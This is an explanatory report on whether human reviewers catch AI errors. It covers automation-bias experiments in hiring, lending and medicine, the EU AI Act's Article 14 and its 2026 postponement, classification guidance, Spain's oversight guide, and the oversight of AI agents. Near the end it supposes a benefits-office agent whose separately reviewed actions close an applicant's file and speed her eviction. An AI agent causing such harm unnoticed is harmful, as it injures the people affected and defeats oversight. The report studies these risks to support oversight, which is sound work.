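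The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, should help some victims. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* explains that the directive makes companies disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect in certain cases, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't cover missing out on a job interview.

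## Do human overseers catch the errors of AI systems?

Other policies besides the AI Act require human oversight without expressly requiring deployers to measure whether it works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. None required anyone to test how well people and the algorithm worked together before the system came into use.

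### Green's case against oversight rules

Twenty of the 41 documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, which broadly means that reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

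Green compared these demands with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people cannot reliably meet them. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly departed from defendants' risk scores, but frequently to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduced automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. In one more encouraging evaluation, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

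The London figure is stronger evidence than the judges' record because it compares the officers' judgments directly with the truth. The judges' record is harder to interpret, since a judge who detains someone with a low score may have misjudged the risk or may have considered something the score leaves out.

Green also argues that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed it without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and letting it change sentences revives the court's own worries about accuracy and due process. Austria's employment service similarly praised an algorithm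 for its objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when the public became concerned. An agency that describes a system in both ways can take credit for its successes and blame staff for its failures.

These cases show how officials use human oversight to defend a system. They do not establish that the officials would have given the system up without it. The minister responsible for the benefits office, for example, might have bought the software anyway to save on salaries. Either way, if the oversight does not work, it falsely reassures the public.

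Green's alternative puts the burden of proof on agencies, which would have to justify both the algorithm and its human oversight in advance. Regulators would assume that the oversight does not work until an agency had evidence that it does. Green does not want to let algorithms run alone.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Whether review improves decisions depends on two things, how many errors the reviewer catches and how many correct outputs she spoils. Suppose a system produces N outputs, of which E are wrong. Reviewers catch a share c of the wrong outputs and wrongly reverse a share r of the correct ones. The number of errors after review is then

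E(1 − c) + r(N − E)

where the first part counts the errors they miss and the second the errors they introduce.

In the benefits office, the handler reviews 100 refusals (N = 100), of which 20 are wrong (E = 20). If she catches half of the wrong refusals (c = 0.5) and reverses one in eight of the correct ones (r = 0.125), she misses 10 errors and introduces 10. That leaves 20 errors, the same number as if she had signed every refusal without reading it.

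When an AI system makes E errors in N decisions, human reviewers may correct a share c of the errors and wrongly change a share r of the correct decisions. Review reduces the number of errors only if r is smaller than cE/(N − E). This is harder to achieve when the system makes fewer errors, because the limit on r is then lower for any given c.

| Wrong outputs in 100 | Share of correct outputs a reviewer can reverse before review stops helping, if she catches half the errors |
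|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 0.5% |

If five of 100 refusals are wrong, a handler will probably catch fewer than half of those errors, since rare errors are harder to notice. If she also wrongly reverses just three of the 95 correct refusals, she does more harm than good on this measure.

But the formula treats all errors as equally bad. In the example with 20 errors before and after review, wrongful refusals fell from 20 to 10, while the office paid 10 people who did not qualify. If the office considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrong payment, this review was well worth having. With the same weighting and five errors in 100, review would remain worthwhile until the handler reversed about 10.5% of correct refusals. An office therefore cannot tell whether its oversight works until it has decided how bad each kind of error is. Some reasons for involving people,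 such as respect for the applicant, do not depend on accuracy.

Estimating c and r requires cases with known answers, including some the system gets right and some it gets wrong. Hiring experiments seldom have such cases because people disagree about who the best candidate is. These experiments can more easily show whether reviewers remove a system's bias or pass it on.

### Hiring and lending decisions

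The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran one of the largest experiments of this kind, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and then played a game in which they could repay money that someone had lent them. The researchers used the results to train software that predicted who would do well.

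Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if the people they chose had performed well. Of these, 460 decided alone. A "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality advised 474, and a "generic" system that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans, advised the other 477. The researchers told the professionals which system they had and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

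The professionals followed both systems to the same limited extent. Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but the software had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers had trained it on the same pool of applicants.

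The professionals often ignored the advice, but it still changed whom they favoured. Those who decided alone favoured women. The fair system removed this preference, while the generic system led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians. Even if nobody obeys a system blindly, a small push in the same direction can disadvantage a whole group when it is repeated over thousands of choices. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices just as much with AI as without it, so they passed on some of the software's bias and added some of their own.

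*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger effect among 528 US adults who were recruited online and were not professional recruiters. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

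Without advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates for a well-paid job, participants chose mostly white candidates about 90% of the time. When it recommended only the non-white candidates, they did so 9% of the time. When the AI's bias was moderate, participants' choices matched it almost exactly. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor.

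This is strong evidence that reviewers can pass on a system's bias, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a bad candidate, because the simulated AI never recommended the unqualified one. The other four candidates were about equally good, so no single recommendation gave participants a reason to object. Each participant also saw only two biased rounds, too few to notice a pattern. A supervisor who compares selection rates over hundreds of applicants can detect this kind of fault far more easily than a recruiter with five CVs.

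Design probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments' results. The European professionals compared applicants who differed in age, education and income, had money at stake and had received a warning. Earlier research also suggests that reliance depends on circumstances. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants who took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more alert to discrimination.

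### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers can measure errors better in medicine, where experts usually agree on the right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

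In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. This difference is averaged over six cases, three of which contained errors in the flawed advice. If the errors affected only those three cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. The trial shows that AI-trained doctors who were free to ignore the advice did not reliably filter out its errors. It does not show that they would have done better alone, because it had no group without AI.

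Specialists seem to be more resistant, at least in a familiar task. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across an important threshold to agree with the AI. They were right to do so 29 times and wrong 38 times, so at that threshold the advice did slightly more harm than good. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). However, the 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among those in which the experts were initially right and the AI was wrong.

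AI advice helped doctors much more in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries with CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites sources for its answers. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

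But the same figures look worse if we treat the doctors as overseers of CORA. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, as calculated from the published counts. The doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of these, so c was about 34%. They finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so r was about 10%. With E at 92, r would have had to stay below about 5% for review to help. The doctors made 128 errors, 36 more than if they had accepted every answer CORA gave. They were answering exam questions rather than checking CORA's work, and they had no patient to examine. Even so, the result shows that people can improve a great deal with AI and still make its output worse.

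When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one did. The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so part of the difference may come from harder questions or from doctors who were already unsure. But the gap is large, and a source that seems to support a wrong answer could plausibly mislead even a reviewer who checks it.

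Most of these results come from written cases, but *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which an AI chatbot assisted some consultations. The researchers could not reliably tell from doctors' notes which consultations the chatbot had assisted, and they found no significant difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence that doctors do not simply copy what AI writes. However, the trial did not measure how often doctors catch its mistakes, because the researchers did not compare the notes with known errors.

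### When the AI does better alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

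The experiments in this analysis predate most research on large language models in medicine, but later trials have not reversed the pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use GPT-4 and conventional resources with doctors who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

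In two further randomised trials, doctors did better with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors with GPT-4 did better in a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Doctors with AI did not reliably outperform AI alone in either trial.

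Defenders of human review can object that written cases favour the AI system, because someone has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and recorded what matters, which is a large part of a doctor's job. The objection also applies to benefits decisions, where a handler who phones an applicant may learn why she resigned, while the software has only the form. An overseer who has information the system lacks can catch errors that the system cannot avoid. The trials, however, mostly tested people who read the same file as a more accurate system, and overseers in that position have much less to offer.

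### What helps overseers

More experienced overseers catch more AI errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a large protective effect of further training, though its breast-imaging simulation included only 20 trainees.

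Experience takes years to acquire, and there is much less evidence that short courses help. The Pakistani doctors made many mistakes despite their 20 hours of training. But because all of them had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

Giving overseers more time may not make them catch more errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave in to wrong advice equally often with and without time pressure, but when they did give in, their errors were larger under time pressure. Those experts looked at every case, whereas the benefits handler with 100 files a day cannot read them all properly. More time would at least let her read the other 68.

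Lawmakers most often propose explanations as the remedy, but the evidence for them is poor. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. An article in The Parliament Magazine reports another in which people who received an explanation of how the algorithm worked still did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an AI system's steps and assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. This is a bad result for a safeguard, since confident reviewers have less reason to ask for help.

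Asking people to form their own judgment before they see the AI's is more promising. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. It does not prevent overreliance, since the dermatologists and the pathology experts recorded their own answers first and still sometimes gave up correct ones. It also uses up most of the time the software was meant to save. But an office that stores the handler's first decision, the system's output and her final decision can see whether she changes her mind in the right cases.

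Authority is harder to test in a laboratory. In the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals discussed how they made decisions. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The group was small and made up of volunteers, but their answers suggest that a formal right to disagree changes little if staff think their employer doesn't want them to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that where an employer measures how many cases staff process, overriding a system should not harm their careers. No experiment described here has tested this.

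The same work recommends training overseers with cases known to be wrong. Such cases can also be used to test overseers, but a small test is imprecise. If a supervisor plants 20 wrong refusals in the benefits handler's pile and she overturns 10, her true rate of catching such errors could be from about 30% to 70%.

Measuring how often she reverses correct decisions takes many more files. Suppose she reverses three of 100 correct refusals. Her true rate could be as low as 1% or as high as 8%. If the system makes five errors in 100 decisions, her review helps at 1% and does harm at 8%, and the office would need several hundred files to tell which is the case. Accurate systems therefore need the largest tests, although they are the ones for which it matters most to know whether review helps.

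### Institutions that expect overseers to fail

Much of this concerns conditions that an individual overseer cannot create. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sarah Sterz and her colleagues, lists four things an overseer needs: the power to change the result, the necessary information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The benefits handler clearly has only the first. She has the necessary information only for the files she has time to read. Her self-control suffers if she is tired or has slipped into confirming everything, and her intentions may not fit the role if she mainly wants to get through her files.

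Because all four are necessary, improving one may achieve nothing. For example, a better display will not help a handler who fears her manager's reaction. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on job design research to suggest that people are more likely to have the right intentions if the work is motivating and they see their contribution as meaningful. It would be hard to make the work motivating and meaningful for someone who confirms refusals all day.

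The conditions describe an overseer who can do the job, but not how often she will succeed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) judges the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, including harm that the human intervention itself causes. This definition covers both parts of the error formula. It also makes success depend on whether errors are detectable at all, which the overseer's motivation cannot change.

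Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. He argues that democracies use elections, courts and public scrutiny to limit the damage officials can do, rather than simply trusting them to be good. He derives six principles for AI oversight from this tradition. Among other things, overseers should have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and take some decisions collectively. The benefits office could rotate its handlers, require a written reason for every reversal and for a sample of confirmed refusals, and have two people separately decide the cases in which someone is most likely to lose their home.

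These measures have a sound rationale but little experimental support so far, and some could backfire. For example, if handlers had to give reasons only when they disagreed with the system, agreeing would become the easier choice.

Under Green's procedure, an agency would test such arrangements before relying on them. It would first consider how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could decide mostly or entirely alone, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, the algorithm should have no part in it. In the other two cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if experiments showed that it improved their decisions.

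The experiments would start with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and then move to the staff who would use the system. Democratic review would follow. One of Green's models for this review is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report and get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The article in The Parliament Magazine calls for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight.

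Such tests would cost money and delay useful systems as well as harmful ones. Their results could also mislead. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies mostly use artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in their ordinary work. A handler who knows she is in an experiment will probably read more carefully than she usually does.

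For this reason Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring after launch, for example by checking whether staff override the system more often for one racial group than another. The Joint Research Centre's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, which the professionals in its experiment had complained of lacking. Behaviour can also change long after launch. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a new risk tool's recommendations but then drifted back towards their old habits, so a test in the first few months would have overstated the tool's lasting effect.

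## Putting Article 14 into practice: classification, guidance, standards and dates

Article 14 does not yet require anyone to build a system that people can oversee, because the European Union's AI omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Parliament and the Council adopted the omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main part of those rules would have applied.

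### When the duty begins

| System | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone software in the eight sensitive areas, such as recruitment or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Private-sector systems already on the market when the rules start | Only after a significant change in design | The same, with a later cut-off |
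| Systems for public authorities already in use when the rules start | 2 August 2030 at the latest | Unchanged |

The benefits office already runs its software, so the office and its supplier have until August 2030 to comply, unless the supplier significantly changes the design. A new system that the office first used in 2028 would have to comply at once.

For private companies, the rule on existing systems may matter more than the 16-month delay. Under the omnibus, the decisive date is when the provider sold the first unit of a type and model. If a software company sells its hiring system to one customer in November 2027, it can still sell the same version to others in 2035 without meeting Article 14. Employers that use this version would have no duties under Article 26 either. The company might have a reason to keep a poor interface for recruiters, because a thorough redesign could bring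 the system under the Act.

The EU's legislators gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards meant to help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. Starting on time would have made compliance more expensive, and authorities in different countries might have interpreted the rules differently. The Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

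The delay is also open to criticism. A company does not need a European standard to give recruiters an override button and enough information to use it. Member states were themselves late in setting up the authorities, then agreed to the extra time in the Council. During the delay, Article 22 of the GDPR still restricts solely automated decisions, but it does little for an applicant whom a badly informed recruiter rejects on the software's recommendation.

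The delay is easier to defend than the exemption for existing private-sector systems, which has no end date if the systems are unchanged. Companies that wait for a standard may avoid building the wrong thing, and the new dates are fixed, so the rules will start even if the standards are late again.

The omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14 but narrowed where it applies directly. AI in machinery will come under the EU's machinery regulation, to which the Commission must add matching requirements by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit specific requirements of the Act, including Article 14, where product law already protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

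The legislators also softened a general duty on AI literacy, so organisations must support their staff in learning about AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 separately requires competent overseers for high-risk systems. Once it applies, meeting the softer duty would not be enough for the benefits office's handlers.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the omnibus as a broad pause. Since 2 August 2026, for example, organisations have had to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. This requirement supports human agency but does not give anyone the power to correct a decision.

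### Does a human reviewer take a system out of the high-risk class?

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, bases classification on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and human involvement cannot change that purpose. Software for assessing benefit claims, for example, has the same purpose whether the software or a handler sends the refusal. The Commission therefore rejects the argument a provider might make to avoid Article 14, that its software only gives advice and a person decides.

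The Commission adds that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If oversight took a system out of the high-risk class, a provider that complied with Article 14 would no longer have to comply with it, and nobody could insist that the handler have the information and controls she needs.

The European Commission would still treat a system as high-risk if its provider excluded high-risk uses in the terms of service but promoted them in marketing.

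Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a page by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the Commission was expected to publish the guidelines by 2 February 2026, took comments until 23 June and has no formal timetable for adopting them. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

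The Commission has also promised guidelines on the requirements themselves, and these matter more for oversight. The omnibus requires them to cover Article 14 and the deployer's duties in Article 26, but sets no deadline for that part. The Commission had not published them when the omnibus became law in July.

### Exemptions for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the eight areas because they hardly influence the decision. The provider can use the exemption if the system is meant to do at least one of the following:

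- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Software that uses an applicant's personal data to predict whether she will commit fraud is therefore high-risk, even if it plays only a small part in the process.

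The draft guidelines contain several examples from public benefits, and some of the tools on either side of the line look much alike.

| Tool | High-risk? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot answers a handler's legal questions about a particular applicant's claim | Yes | The answers influence her decision, although she remains responsible for it |
| A chatbot looks up facts for her, such as the applicant's age | No | It supplies existing information without assessing the claim |
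| Software flags possible fraud, and a person then investigates | Yes | A flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal |
| Software translates an application from another language | No | The translation is necessary but does not determine eligibility |

The benefits office's system recommends refusals, so it is clearly high-risk. The supplier could not avoid that classification by selling the system as several harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

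A more doubtful example is software that summarises medical reports for a handler deciding on healthcare benefits. The Commission considers it exempt because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before she decides. But the summary is of little use if she has to read the reports anyway, and if she is short of time she will probably read only the summary. If the summary omits that the patient cannot climb stairs, it may affect the outcome as much as a recommendation would.

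The experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect her to notice the omission. The exemption relies on careful human review, but an exempt system falls outside Articles 14 and 26, so those articles would not require anyone to train her or give her enough information to oversee it.

The Commission could reply that it interprets the exemption narrowly and that an exempt system must not materially influence decisions. But classification depends on the intended purpose, so a provider could point to instructions that tell handlers to read every report, even if most of its customers bought the software so that handlers could skip that reading.

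An office could use the exemption for detecting patterns to check its own handlers. An AI tool might compare their completed decisions with similar past cases and send the unusual ones to a supervisor. But if the tool also evaluated the handlers' personal characteristics, it would be profiling them, and the exemption would no longer apply. An office that only wants to know which handlers confirm every refusal can count the confirmations without AI.

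Providers decide whether their own systems qualify for the exemption from high-risk classification. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus removed two items from the information required for registration. A market surveillance authority can demand the documents, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy.

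### The Spanish supervisor's guide

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, has already written a practical guide to human oversight under Article 14. It wrote the guide as part of a pilot scheme in which companies worked with experts and authorities on the Act's requirements. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the omnibus.

AESIA recommends more human involvement than Article 14 expressly requires. For high-risk uses, it usually advises having a human in the loop, meaning that a person validates each action before it takes effect, even when there are many. In one of its examples, software proposes how much aid each family should receive, and a public official examines each application and sets the amount. If the benefits office followed this advice, it would hold back every refusal until a handler had approved it.

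AESIA defines human-on-the-loop oversight as the possibility of reversing an action afterwards. It is less keen on this kind of oversight because some harm to people's rights is hard to undo. The OECD uses the same term for a veto before the action, so an office that reports having a human on the loop should specify whether its staff can intervene before the letter goes out or only afterwards. The agency wants a human in command in every case.

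The most useful measure in the guide is a "forced error" mode, which the provider builds into the system to deliberately produce some wrong outputs. The deployer uses it to test and train overseers before the system goes live. For example, the aid software might propose an amount that does not fit a family's income, and the official should notice the error, mark it and enter the right amount.

AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could become a real one. The precaution is sensible, but it makes the test less realistic. An office that instead planted old applications among the handler's daily files would have to keep them separate from real claims and block any letters about them.

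AESIA asks deployers to analyse how people respond to the deliberate errors, but not how often they override correct proposals. A deployer would have to measure that too.

Under the guide, the system should also record both what it proposed or did and what the person finally decided, so that oversight can be checked later. Staff should be able to switch the system off immediately, and a continuity plan should keep the service running when they do. AESIA also wants organisations to assess what staff have learned from their training, because attendance alone is weak evidence of learning.

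The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that providers and deployers can prepare. Twenty-four of them cover either how the system supports the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and cybersecurity, or the screens for monitoring those requirements. The list includes manuals for the forced-error mode but not the results of using it, so a company could prepare all 32 documents without showing how many errors its overseers catch.

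### The European and international standards

European standards could eventually give companies more certainty than a national guide. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the corresponding requirement of the Act. The first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, came out in October 2026. European Parliament Research reported that month that the others were still being developed.

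Human oversight originally shared a draft standard with transparency and logging (the automatic recording of what a system does), and AESIA's guide still refers to that combined draft. The drafters have since separated the subjects. Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), now covers only logging. Part 3 still combined transparency with human oversight when Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), listed the project in March 2026, but the current draft covers only human oversight.

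DIN, the German standards body, published the English text of Part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. The draft sets out terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector. DIN sells it for at least 105.20 euros, which is little for a software company but may discourage an applicant or a small charity from commenting.

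The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it will help providers more than deployers. If the benefits software met the final standard, the supplier could rely on the presumption that the software complied with Article 14, but the office would still have to satisfy Article 26 itself.

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC are preparing guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which reached the draft stage in November 2025, according to DIN's *Information technology*. They are also preparing ISO/IEC 24970, which contains requirements for logging events in AI systems. DIN lists a final draft for its adoption as a European standard. Good logs would help an auditor check whether a handler is careful, though they would not make the handler more careful.

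### What an auditor could check

An auditor who visited the benefits office could already check many of these measures.

| Question | How the auditor could check | Is there a numerical minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the handler reverse a refusal? | Ask her to do it on a test file | None needed |
| Can staff stop the system safely? | Run the stop procedure and see what happens to waiting applicants | None |
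| Does she have time to read the files? | Compare the number of files with her hours and the times in the log | None |
| Has she learned from her training? | Look at her assessment, not just the attendance list | None |
| Does she catch errors without adding many? | Test her on both correct and incorrect outputs | None |

The supervisor could detect a serious failure from the log and the daily sample, even without a special test. In a month of 20 working days, the system proposes 2,000 refusals, and the supervisor has 200 of them reassessed from scratch. If 40 of the 200 are wrong, there are probably about 400 wrong refusals that month. Suppose that, according to the log, the handler overturned only 12. Even if she was right every time, she caught about 3% of the errors.

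A high number of reversals would be harder to interpret. If she had overturned 400, the auditor would also have to reassess a sample of them to judge whether she had overturned the right ones.

The auditor could report these results but would have no official pass mark. The Act, the Commission's draft guidelines and AESIA's guide do not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or a maximum share of correct outputs they may reverse. They also do not set a minimum review time, a maximum number of files per person, or the number of cases a test should contain.

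The final European standard could fill some of these gaps, but a single figure for every sector would be hard to justify. Five minutes may be enough to check a date on a form but far too little to review a long medical history. Requiring a detection rate on its own could also make oversight worse, because reviewers could most easily reach it by overturning nearly every decision.

Regulators could instead require each deployer to publish how it weighs different kinds of error, along with test results showing whether human review helps under that weighting. AESIA's forced-error exercise could supply some of this evidence.

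## Human oversight of AI agents

An auditor can test the benefits handler because the office's software produces one verdict for each application, which the handler confirms or overturns. An AI agent, by contrast, works toward a goal largely by itself, through many steps, and takes actions such as sending messages or running code. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. They argue that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as work, because the agent also decides which procedure to follow. The agent can misread the goal or plan badly, and someone who checks only the final result may not notice.

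### Two thousand actions a day

Suppose the office replaces its software with an agent that handles 100 applications a day from start to finish. For each one it takes 20 actions, such as reading a payslip, asking an employer for dates or updating the file. A person who spent 30 seconds reviewing each of the day's 2,000 actions would need nearly 17 hours. An agent working at an even pace over an eight-hour day would act about every 14 seconds, so unless the office makes it wait, it will take about two more actions during each review.

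Small error rates also add up. If each action is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. About 18 applications a day would then contain at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, but a date misread in the second step could affect the 18 steps after it.

Reviewing actions one at a time can miss harm that no single action causes. Suppose the agent writes to an applicant's old address to ask for a missing payslip. Two weeks later it records that she has not replied, closes her application as incomplete and informs the housing department, which stops delaying her eviction. Each action follows the office's rules, and handlers reviewing them separately would have little reason to object. A rule that a person must sign every refusal would not protect her, because the agent never proposes a refusal.

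Several agents may also share the work. An OECD blog post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, uses "agentic AI" for systems of co-ordinated agents that divide up tasks and work for long periods with little human supervision. One agent in the benefits office might read the documents and another write the letters. If the first leaves out the applicant's new address, the second can send a letter to the wrong place without making any mistake of its own.

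### When an agent counts as high-risk

Under the AI Act, an agent's risk class depends on its intended purpose, and adding a human reviewer does not change that class. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat agents that work through linked actions as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The letter-writing agent would be part of a high-risk system, although writing letters is harmless by itself. An agent that only booked rooms for appeal hearings could remain outside that system, because it is separable and does not influence anyone's case.

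Many companies sell agents for general office work. According to the European Commission's draft, such a product counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A provider can avoid this by clearly excluding those uses in all its materials. But if a benefits office sets up the agent to assess claims anyway, it changes the intended purpose and may take on the provider's obligations. The office would then have to ensure that the system meets Article 14, although it probably cannot alter the model or much of the interface.

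A very autonomous agent can therefore fall outside Article 14. An agent that pays a company's suppliers and deletes old customer records is not high-risk just because it works unsupervised, whereas a simple AI system that ranks job applicants normally is. The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares eleven legal and policy frameworks, including the AI Act and the OECD Recommendation, and argues that there is a structural failure in how they deal with agents. It warns of safe harbours for the design decisions that determine whether an agent causes harm.

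### Autonomy and the stop button under Article 14

Article 14 requires oversight commensurate with a system's autonomy, but does not specify how many approvals a given level of autonomy requires. For a more autonomous agent, the office could have staff approve more of its actions or have the supplier limit what it can do. The rule that overseers must be able to override or reverse an output is more helpful. A handler can reopen a closed file, but she cannot take back a letter that has told a landlord about someone's debts. She can override an action like that only if the agent waits for her approval before taking it.

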